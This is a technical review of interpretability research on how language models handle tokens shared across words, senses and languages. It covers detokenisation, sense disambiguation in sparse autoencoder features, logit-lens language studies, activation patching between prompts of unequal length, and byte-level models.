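The model starts from the same vector for "fr" wherever it occurs, and each layer can add information from the surrounding text. A feature can therefore separate the "fr" in base64 from the "fr" in a language tag only if the model has added such information by the layer where the autoencoder reads.

Most language models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Space", which could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The model can add facts about Seattle only at the later token "Needle". Similarly, if "fr" opens a base64 string and nothing before it indicates encoded data, no layer can resolve the ambiguity at "fr" itself.

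Among cases where the earlier text does help, researchers have mostly studied how models join fragments into words and how they choose between the senses of a whole word.

### An internal vocabulary

Joining fragments is called detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian".

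Feucht and colleagues found that models seem to discard information about a word's individual tokens once they have recognised the word. For example, the tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and little trace of these pieces remains afterwards. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it from the vector at that position. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of multi-token words and names, but not at other tokens. This drop is a tendency and doesn't reliably identify words. A method that used it to list the model's internal vocabulary found under 2% of the multi-token words in the test text.

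Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model combines the fragments of a word into a representation of the whole word. They split single-token words at random, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at the last fragment was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other token's. By layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, this was true of more than 80% of words. For words that have no token of their own, they inserted the last fragment's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. The model wrote the right word 64% of the time with vectors from the best layers, but for 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word.

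A simple classifier could distinguish real words from nonsense made by shuffling the same fragments. Its accuracy was 89% at layer 13 when it read the last fragment, but only 61% when it read the one before. The model apparently recognises the complete word, not just a familiar run of fragments.

### Turning "error" into "poor"

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention gathers the fragments of a split word and an MLP then retrieves the word from memory. Busigin and Pinter tested this proposal in Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on a word as a single token and again on the same word split in two. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the whole word's vector and the last fragment's vector at layer 30 of 32. The model's top next-token prediction after the split word matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the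 highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

They then collected over 12,000 pairs of split words that shared a fragment, where one split worked and the other failed.

| Shared fragment | Split that works | Canonicity | Split that fails | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 |
| First | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 |

When "poor" is split into "po" + "or" and "error" into "err" + "or", the model starts from the same vector at "or", so any difference there must come through attention to the earlier fragment. In "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od"), the earlier fragment available to attention is the same, so the difference has to come from how the model processes the last fragment.

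Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components responsible. In this method, the experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's result moves towards the first run's, the copied activation carried information that affects the result. Busigin and Pinter copied activations from the successful split into the failed one and measured how closely the final vector resembled the successful word, such as "poor".

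When the pairs shared their last fragment, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) raised this similarity from 0.44 to 0.69 on average. An undisturbed successful split scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component did. Copying the same component from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The effect also seems particular to fragments. On a measure that suits both split words and ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 51% of the gap for split words and about 6% for the phrases.

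When the pairs shared their first fragment, the attention patch closed 1% of the gap and copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with information from the current fragment. The signal is slight, and three attention heads carry most of it. Their output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word.

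The MLP's effect seems gradual. Busigin and Pinter multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined at higher factors. They found no threshold and concluded that the MLP doesn't retrieve words in the all-or-nothing way the earlier account suggested. However, these figures are averages over many words, which can rise smoothly even if each word switches abruptly at a different factor.

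Words split into more pieces take more layers to process. For a two-piece word, the vector at the last piece carries enough information by layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. For a six-piece word, this takes until layer 6. Each piece in between passes information along over a window of two or three layers.

### Twelve models

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, but the depth varied. For words in two pieces, some models closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers and others took 5 to 10. The slower models all learn a separate vector for each absolute position in the text, while in the faster ones attention can use the distance between tokens directly. The models did not split this way by size, training data or tokeniser. Busigin and Pinter suspect that the slower models must first compute which token is adjacent, but they have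 not tested this.

The difference matters for GPT-2 small, which many autoencoder studies use. It belongs to the slower type and has only 12 layers. It was not tested in the study, but the larger GPT-2 models needed 7 layers to combine the pieces of words split in two and up to 17 for words split in four. Features from GPT-2 small's early layers may well describe words whose pieces the model has not yet fully combined.

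### When the model reads a fragment wrongly

The word "advanced" can be split into "ad" + "vanced" or "advance" + "d". After the first split, Llama 2 7B predicts words such as "technology", as it does after the whole word. After the second, it treats "d" as the start of a new word and predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet".

| Word | Split that works | Canonicity | Split that fails | Canonicity |
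|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

Busigin and Pinter chose these words from those with the largest differences, so they are not typical. The failures even include the splits a person would find natural, "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n". This may be because thousands of words share the token "d" at their beginning or end, whereas "vanced" hardly occurs outside "advanced" and so nearly identifies the word by itself. The study doesn't test this explanation, and "nder" and "ied" fail despite being longer. The tokeniser would also never produce "advance" + "d" in ordinary text, so the model had little chance to learn what it means.

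A probe can detect such failures early. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average layer 2 vector for failed splits from the average for successful ones, then scored new words by how far their vectors lay along the resulting direction. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences, where 0.5 is guessing. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the test left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

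All of this evidence comes from experiments that artificially split words that have their own token. Rare words and names, which the tokeniser normally splits, have no whole-word vector to compare with.

### Single letters and parts of parts

Single characters are the most widely shared tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single-character tokens. They counted how many of the questions' usual tokens reappeared among the five tokens closest to the model's internal vectors. At the best layer, 51% to 97% did, depending on the model and the questions.

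The models also depended on the recovered words. Accuracy fell substantially when Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the vectors at its own characters starting in early layers, but changed little when they started in later layers. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers reduced recovery, which is consistent with the role of early attention in Llama 2 7B.

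But recovering more words did not always mean better answers. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% of the tokens but scored 36 percentage points lower than on normal text, while Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% and scored only 2 points lower. Timing may explain part of this difference. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and it recovered the rest too late to affect the answer much.

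Models also build words in steps. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that when a tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", the model forms "Lay" in layer 1 and the full name in layer 5. The researchers wanted to add such intermediate pieces to a model's vocabulary, which requires one vector per piece. But a piece like "the" has several, because it occurs inside both "they" and "either". When the model reaches "the" in "they", it hasn't yet seen the "y", so the difference between these vectors must come from earlier text, such as the "ei" in "either".

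Mehta and colleagues compared averaging the candidates with keeping the one from the earliest layer at which the piece appeared. Keeping the earliest scored four to five points higher on reading comprehension in Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, but made no difference in Amharic. The advantage shrank to two points or less, and disappeared in Burmese, once they also excluded very short pieces and gave priority to whole words, so that "cat" took its vector from "cat" and not from "caterpillar".

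### Words with several senses

For a word like "space", the model has to use the rest of the text to choose a sense. The benchmark by Minegishi and colleagues gives some idea of how well features reflect this choice by checking whether a word's strongest feature changes with its meaning. In one pair of sentences containing "space", the strongest feature promoted "flight" and "gravity" when the word meant outer space, and the strongest feature promoted "Layout" and "vacated" when it meant a gap between teeth.

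Results over the whole benchmark are weaker. The table shows public autoencoders for three models, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Autoencoder | Same meaning, same feature | Different meaning, different feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Even the best of them had the same strongest feature for both members of 62% of the pairs with different meanings. Making the autoencoder larger raised accuracy only up to a point. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60% with 8 times as many features as dimensions to 67% with 64 times as many, then fell to 66% with 128 times as many.

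Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help separate a token's senses. From about layer 6 of GPT-2 small onward, the strongest feature changed more often when the token's meaning changed. In layer 4, it changed more often in autoencoders trained on attention output than in those trained on the MLP's output or the residual stream.

The evidence for both conclusions is one-sided because it leaves out the pairs with the same meaning. The attention autoencoders did worse on the score that includes those pairs, so some of the changes in their strongest feature had nothing to do with sense. Deeper autoencoders also reconstructed their input less accurately, which could make their strongest feature more erratic. For autoencoders of equal size, overall accuracy was 66% in layer 4 and 64% in layer 6. The benchmark gives little reason to think that features in layer 6 represent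 senses better overall, though the model itself may represent them better there.

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) merged pairs of unrelated words in recipes and children's stories into single invented words. For example, they replaced both "marmelade" and "structure" with "structalade". They also merged words with similar meanings, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". They then trained small six-layer models from scratch on the altered text. The models' internal vectors for words like "structalade" reflected which original word was meant, but those for words like "papango" stayed general.

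One plausible reason is that similar text follows "mango" and "papaya", so telling them apart would barely improve the model's predictions. By that reasoning, a model should learn to separate the uses of "fr", since what follows it in base64 looks nothing like what follows it in a language tag. But separating uses has a drawback, as Regneri and colleagues found that the models predicted passages containing the ambiguous words less accurately than other passages.

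### Are deeper layers always better?

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared vectors for words such as "bank" in pairs of sentences that called for different senses (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*). They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors in each layer. They also swapped the vectors between the sentences and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the predictions for the sentence the vector came from.

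| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Matching predictions after a swap: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The cosine distance between the two senses was largest in the middle layers and shrank in the late ones, even as the predictions they led to grew more different. Scott and colleagues infer that late layers keep the distinction in a form that cosine distance largely doesn't capture.

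Swaps in late layers are weak evidence for this, because a model computes its prediction at a position from the vector there, and a late swap replaces almost all the information it uses. Swaps in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because the model still has many layers in which to restore the original sense and mostly doesn't.

Another difficulty is that in at least one pair of test sentences, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue comes after the ambiguous word. A left-to-right model therefore has identical vectors at "pen" in both sentences and makes identical predictions there. The study describes measuring at the ambiguous word, but this pair passed its check that the two sentences lead to different predictions, so some of the measurements may come from later positions. The measurements need repeating with sentences that always put the clue first, to see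 whether the distance still rises and falls.

### Choosing a layer for shared tokens

A feature should look more mixed if a researcher reads it before the model has resolved an ambiguity than after. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have followed a shared token such as "fr" through a model's layers with comparable autoencoders. The closest case is the BERT feature for "left", which stopped responding to the wrong senses of the word between layers 0 and 4. That case covers only one word, and BERT can also use the text that follows it.

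Features could become mixed again near the output, for a different reason. An autoencoder's reconstruction error increases only slightly when it leaves out a distinction that makes up a small part of the vector. If the senses of a word do move closer together in late layers, an autoencoder there might merge them even though the model's predictions depend on the difference. Scott and colleagues did not use autoencoders, so this too is untested.

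The results on detokenisation don't automatically apply to contexts like base64. A model rebuilds "poor" by combining one or a few neighbouring fragments into a known word. The pieces of a base64 string don't form a word, and the evidence that they are base64 may be spread over many tokens or come from a label further back in the text.

The two tasks may also happen at different depths. Busigin and Pinter fitted a probe to isolated words. It worked almost as well on words in sentences at the layer where detokenisation was nearly complete, but got worse in deeper layers. They attribute this to wider context reaching the last fragment only in later layers. So a layer could be deep enough to contain finished words but too shallow to show how the model interprets "fr". Some contexts can be recognised without many layers, though, since the one-layer model has features for base64 and DNA.

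To find the layer at which a model distinguishes two uses of "fr", a researcher could collect examples from base64 and from language tags, using only those where the preceding text shows which use is meant. At each layer, they would train a linear classifier on the model's activations to separate the two uses, and compare it with the best single autoencoder feature. If both fail, the model has probably not yet resolved the ambiguity in a form that a linear classifier can detect. If only the feature fails, the activations contain the distinction, but the autoencoder has either failed to capture it or spread it over several features.

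## What do ambiguous tokens do to other interpretability methods?

Shared tokens also cause errors in methods that don't use sparse autoencoders. For example, to find the layer at which a model settles on an answer, researchers often apply the logit lens at every layer and record the probability of the answer's first token. If the answer is "New York", they track "New", which could also begin "New Delhi" or "New Zealand".

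### Answers that begin alike

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) measured how common such collisions are in tests of factual knowledge. For each of 47 relations, such as the one between a person and their university, it calculated the share of possible answers whose first token also begins another answer. The share exceeded 25% for six relations, including mothers' names (61%), fathers' names (58%) and universities (45%), where 29 of the 69 answers begin with "University". If people were spread evenly over the universities, a model that always predicted "University" would score 42% even if it encoded no information about where anyone studied.

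Answers with opposite meanings can also share a first token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) measured how strongly models held seven possible stances, two of which, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree", start with the same token in the Qwen and Llama tokenisers. The study therefore multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of the second token given the first. For example, if "Strongly" has a probability of 60% and is followed by "Disagree" 90% of the time and "Agree" 10% of the time, "Strongly Disagree" gets 54% and "Strongly Agree" gets 6%.

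This works when the researcher has a short list of answers. With a larger set, it is easier to choose answers that don't collide. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) mostly did this, though it says some collisions may remain.

### Words that begin alike in two languages

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama 2 uses English as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. In one task, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, and they compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and the English "flower" at each layer. They chose test words to avoid overlap between languages, because a token such as "an", which is common in English, French and German, can't show which language the model is using.

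For Chinese, they used 139 single-token words with single-token English translations. They translated these into German, French and Russian, then dropped mistranslations and any word that shared its first token with the English word, as "photographier" does with "photograph". This left 115 Russian words, 104 German and 56 French. Russian uses a different alphabet from English, so overlap with English probably explains much of the difference between Russian and French.

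Many of the remaining words had no token of their own, so the team added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow". This counts the word however the model splits it, but it brings back some ambiguity, since "f" and "fl" could also begin "fleur". For Chinese words, the sum includes the first byte of the character. For 花 ("flower"), that byte is E8, which begins 4,096 characters.

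In the largest model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 of 80, and Chinese took over only after that. The exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest tokenisation may be the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

Later studies have handled overlap in different ways. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) does not separate Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters, and reports only English against everything else.

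*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) estimates the probability of the whole answer, which removes most collisions but not those where one word is the beginning of another. If a tokeniser splits "photograph" into "photo" + "graph" and "photographier" into "photo" + "graph" + "ier", the English word's estimated probability is always at least as high as the French word's, unless the estimate also includes whatever marks the end of the word.

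In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) reused the sum over starting tokens but kept words that overlap with English. If "photo" has a probability of 50% at some layer, this score adds that 50% to both English and French, whichever word the model goes on to write. For ordinary text, they decoded short continuations from intermediate layers and ran a language classifier on them, rather than relying on first tokens. They also checked which language's typical activations each internal vector resembled.

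These two methods often disagreed about the dominant language. Continuations decoded with the logit lens gave English more weight than the vector comparison did. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the model, and they have no known correct answer to check either method against. They didn't test whether shared tokens contribute to the disagreement.

Excluding overlapping words can also hide part of what a model does. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested how well it translated single words during training. It first learned word pairs whose tokens overlap completely. It began to translate pairs with no shared tokens only after about 11 billion tokens of training, and until then its most common error was copying.

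Some of the model's errors started from a shared token. When the prompt called for a French translation of the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), the model copied "irr" and completed it as "irréparable" instead of giving the correct answer, "erroné". A researcher who looked only at "irr" couldn't have told whether the model was copying a German word or starting a French one.

Körner and colleagues scored whole words by averaging the log-probabilities of their tokens, supplying the correct earlier tokens for each one. They acknowledge that this favours some words over others because of how the tokeniser splits them. For example, if a word's first token has a probability of 1% and its second has a probability of 90% given the first, the word gets the same score as a single-token word with a probability of 9.5%, even though its own probability is only 0.9%.

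Another approach is to explain the reading by features instead of tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) did this for a Ministral model whose intermediate prediction was "einf", a German fragment that could begin "einfach" ("simple") or "einfügen" ("to insert"). The features behind this prediction were about simplicity, as were those behind the model's later prediction, "straightforward".

### Paired prompts with different numbers of tokens

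Activation patching usually copies activations between matching positions in two prompts. If one prompt has a one-token name where the other has a two-token name, every later token is shifted by one position, and the experimenter would copy one word's activation into another word's position.

As a precaution, researchers usually keep only pairs that have the same number of tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, and kept the number of tokens in each example fixed. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined whether models infer facts about a drug from parts of its name by comparing real names with versions containing nonsense. It required all four versions of each name, and the prompts around them, to have equal numbers of tokens. It also required a clear difference in the model's answers, which left 168 sets.

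This makes the sample depend on the tokeniser. A drug drops out if its altered name splits into an extra piece, even if nothing is unusual about the drug or what the model has learned about it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged text, had to leave two kinds of damage out of its patching experiments because they change the number of tokens. It included spelling errors only when they left that number unchanged. Many misspellings break a familiar word into more tokens, so the ones it kept may be easier for a model to repair than typical misspellings.

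Tokens can play different roles even when two inputs have the same number of them. Llama 2 7B recovers "gender" much better from "g" + "ender" than from "ge" + "nder", although both splits have two tokens.

A shared first token causes a different problem. Suppose two prompts are identical until one has "New York" and the other has "New Delhi". A left-to-right model has the same activations at "New" in both, so patching there can't have any effect. An experimenter who averaged over many pairs of names could conclude that models make little use of a name's first token just because some of the pairs share one. Reporting the results separately for pairs with different first tokens would avoid this.

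Some studies adjust the prompts or the positions instead of discarding pairs. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens until each segment has the same length in both prompts. Because padding can change the model's answer, the study then discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares prompts with different sums of money and lengths of time, which take different numbers of tokens. It matches markers such as section headings, then matches the positions between them proportionally. This puts each activation in the right part of the prompt, but an activation from a number could still land on a unit of time.

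Patching only the last token avoids the problem. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) did this between translation prompts in different languages. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took the vector at the end of a prompt that the model translated well and copied it into a prompt that it translated badly. Both prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon, so the sentences before that can be any length.

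In Gemma 3 4B, copying the vector at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. A vector from the matching sentence began to have more effect than an unrelated one at layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% when it was copied at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with an unrelated vector stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English came later, at about layer 24.

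Qian and Scherrer identified the output language with a classifier and by checking for letters or scripts that only one of the two languages uses, such as ø in Norwegian and ö in Swedish. Their evidence for an early English stage therefore doesn't depend on first tokens, so the similar result for Llama 2 is less likely to be due to the choice of words.

However, patching the last token can only reveal information that has reached that position, so it can't show what the model did at an ambiguous token further back. Even at the last token, patching didn't change which of the closely related target languages the model wrote, although features there distinguished between them.

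### Explaining features that fire on fragments

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that fragments confuse the language models that write descriptions of features. Each feature in their autoencoder is either on or off. For each one, they gave GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini five tokens that activated it, with the surrounding sentences, and asked what the tokens had in common. The same model then judged whether the description fitted other tokens, and the share of "yes" answers was the feature's score.

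Feature 5949 in layer 14 of Llama 3.2 1B fires on tokens that end in "em". Four of the five examples in the paper are from the word "trembled", and the fifth is from "lem me guess". The explaining model gave the description "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", which scored zero.

There is good evidence that the explainer was partly at fault. Its instructions gave "words ending in 'ing'" as an example answer, so it could have named a spelling pattern, but they prohibited terms such as "BPE Subword Token". The explainer also had to say what the tokens meant in examples where nearly all the surrounding words were about trembling. Cho and colleagues point out that language models are often poor at noticing spelling.

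The choice of explainer also affects the scores of other features. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 5,956 features scored above zero when GPT-4.1-mini described and judged them, and 6,805 did with GPT-4.1. The features were the same, so the difference must come from the explainer.

But "ends in 'em'" may not be the right description either. The word "them" also ends in "em" and is far more frequent in fiction than "trembled", yet it isn't among the five examples. The feature might respond only to word fragments, or only to a few particular tokens. If so, a better explainer that answered "tokens ending in 'em'" would still be partly wrong.

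A researcher could settle this without a language model by listing every vocabulary entry that ends in "em", separating whole words from fragments, and counting how often the feature fires on each in a large sample of text. If a simple spelling rule predicts the activations well, the explainer or the judge caused the low score, and giving the judge the correct rule would show which. If no rule works, and the feature's effects on the output have nothing in common either, the low score is due to the feature itself.

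The distinction matters when researchers use average scores to compare autoencoders. Cho and colleagues argue that their autoencoder scores lower on average because it captures features that are harder to describe. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, keeping only the 3,500 highest-scoring of its 5,464 active features raised the average from 0.38 to 0.57, slightly above that of the best competing design. But they didn't remove the competitors' low-scoring features, so the comparison favours their autoencoder.

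They also found that the activations behind three low-scoring features were more scattered than those behind three high-scoring ones. They took this as a sign that the low-scoring features are harder to extract, but features with no consistent meaning would produce the same scatter.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads single bytes has no merged tokens, so the tokeniser can't split "gender" in two different places or prevent "8" from being followed by "9". But using bytes makes sharing much worse, because there are only 256 of them. The byte for "f" is the same in "fleur", "flower", base64 and computer code. Any list of more than 26 answers that start with lower-case English letters must include two with the same first byte.

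In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a billion-parameter byte-level model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model kept attending to the same position while copying several bytes in a row. The model therefore seems to gather information about a group of bytes at one position, much as other models gather information about a split word at its last token.

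Attention alone doesn't show that the gathered information is sufficient, so the team tested this by intervention. They used a smaller byte model to divide text into stretches averaging about four bytes, then replaced the vectors within each stretch with their mean in layers 21 to 27 of the larger byte model's 28. Without retraining, the larger model performed nearly as well on a range of tasks, while the performance of a comparable model that reads ordinary tokens fell sharply under the same treatment. By those layers, the larger byte model apparently no longer needs a separate vector for each byte.

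Wang and colleagues also gave the model learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, not just for single bytes, so the input for "r" can already differ depending on whether "f" came before it. A model without the sequence vectors might need more layers to build the same groups.

Byte models would remove some difficulties for interpretability researchers and add others. Two names line up for patching whenever they have the same number of bytes, which is easy to check, but "Paris" and "London" no longer line up. An answer's first byte would be less informative than its first token, and the byte model's errors were largest near the boundaries between groups, where an answer would usually begin. A feature that fires on the byte "e" in one kind of text would be hard to describe from a list of the bytes that activate it.

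Byte models might still be useful for explaining features. On a test of spelling and word manipulation, the byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6%, compared with 76.4% for the model that reads ordinary tokens. Such a model might be better at detecting that a feature's tokens all end in "em", although nobody appears to have tried this.
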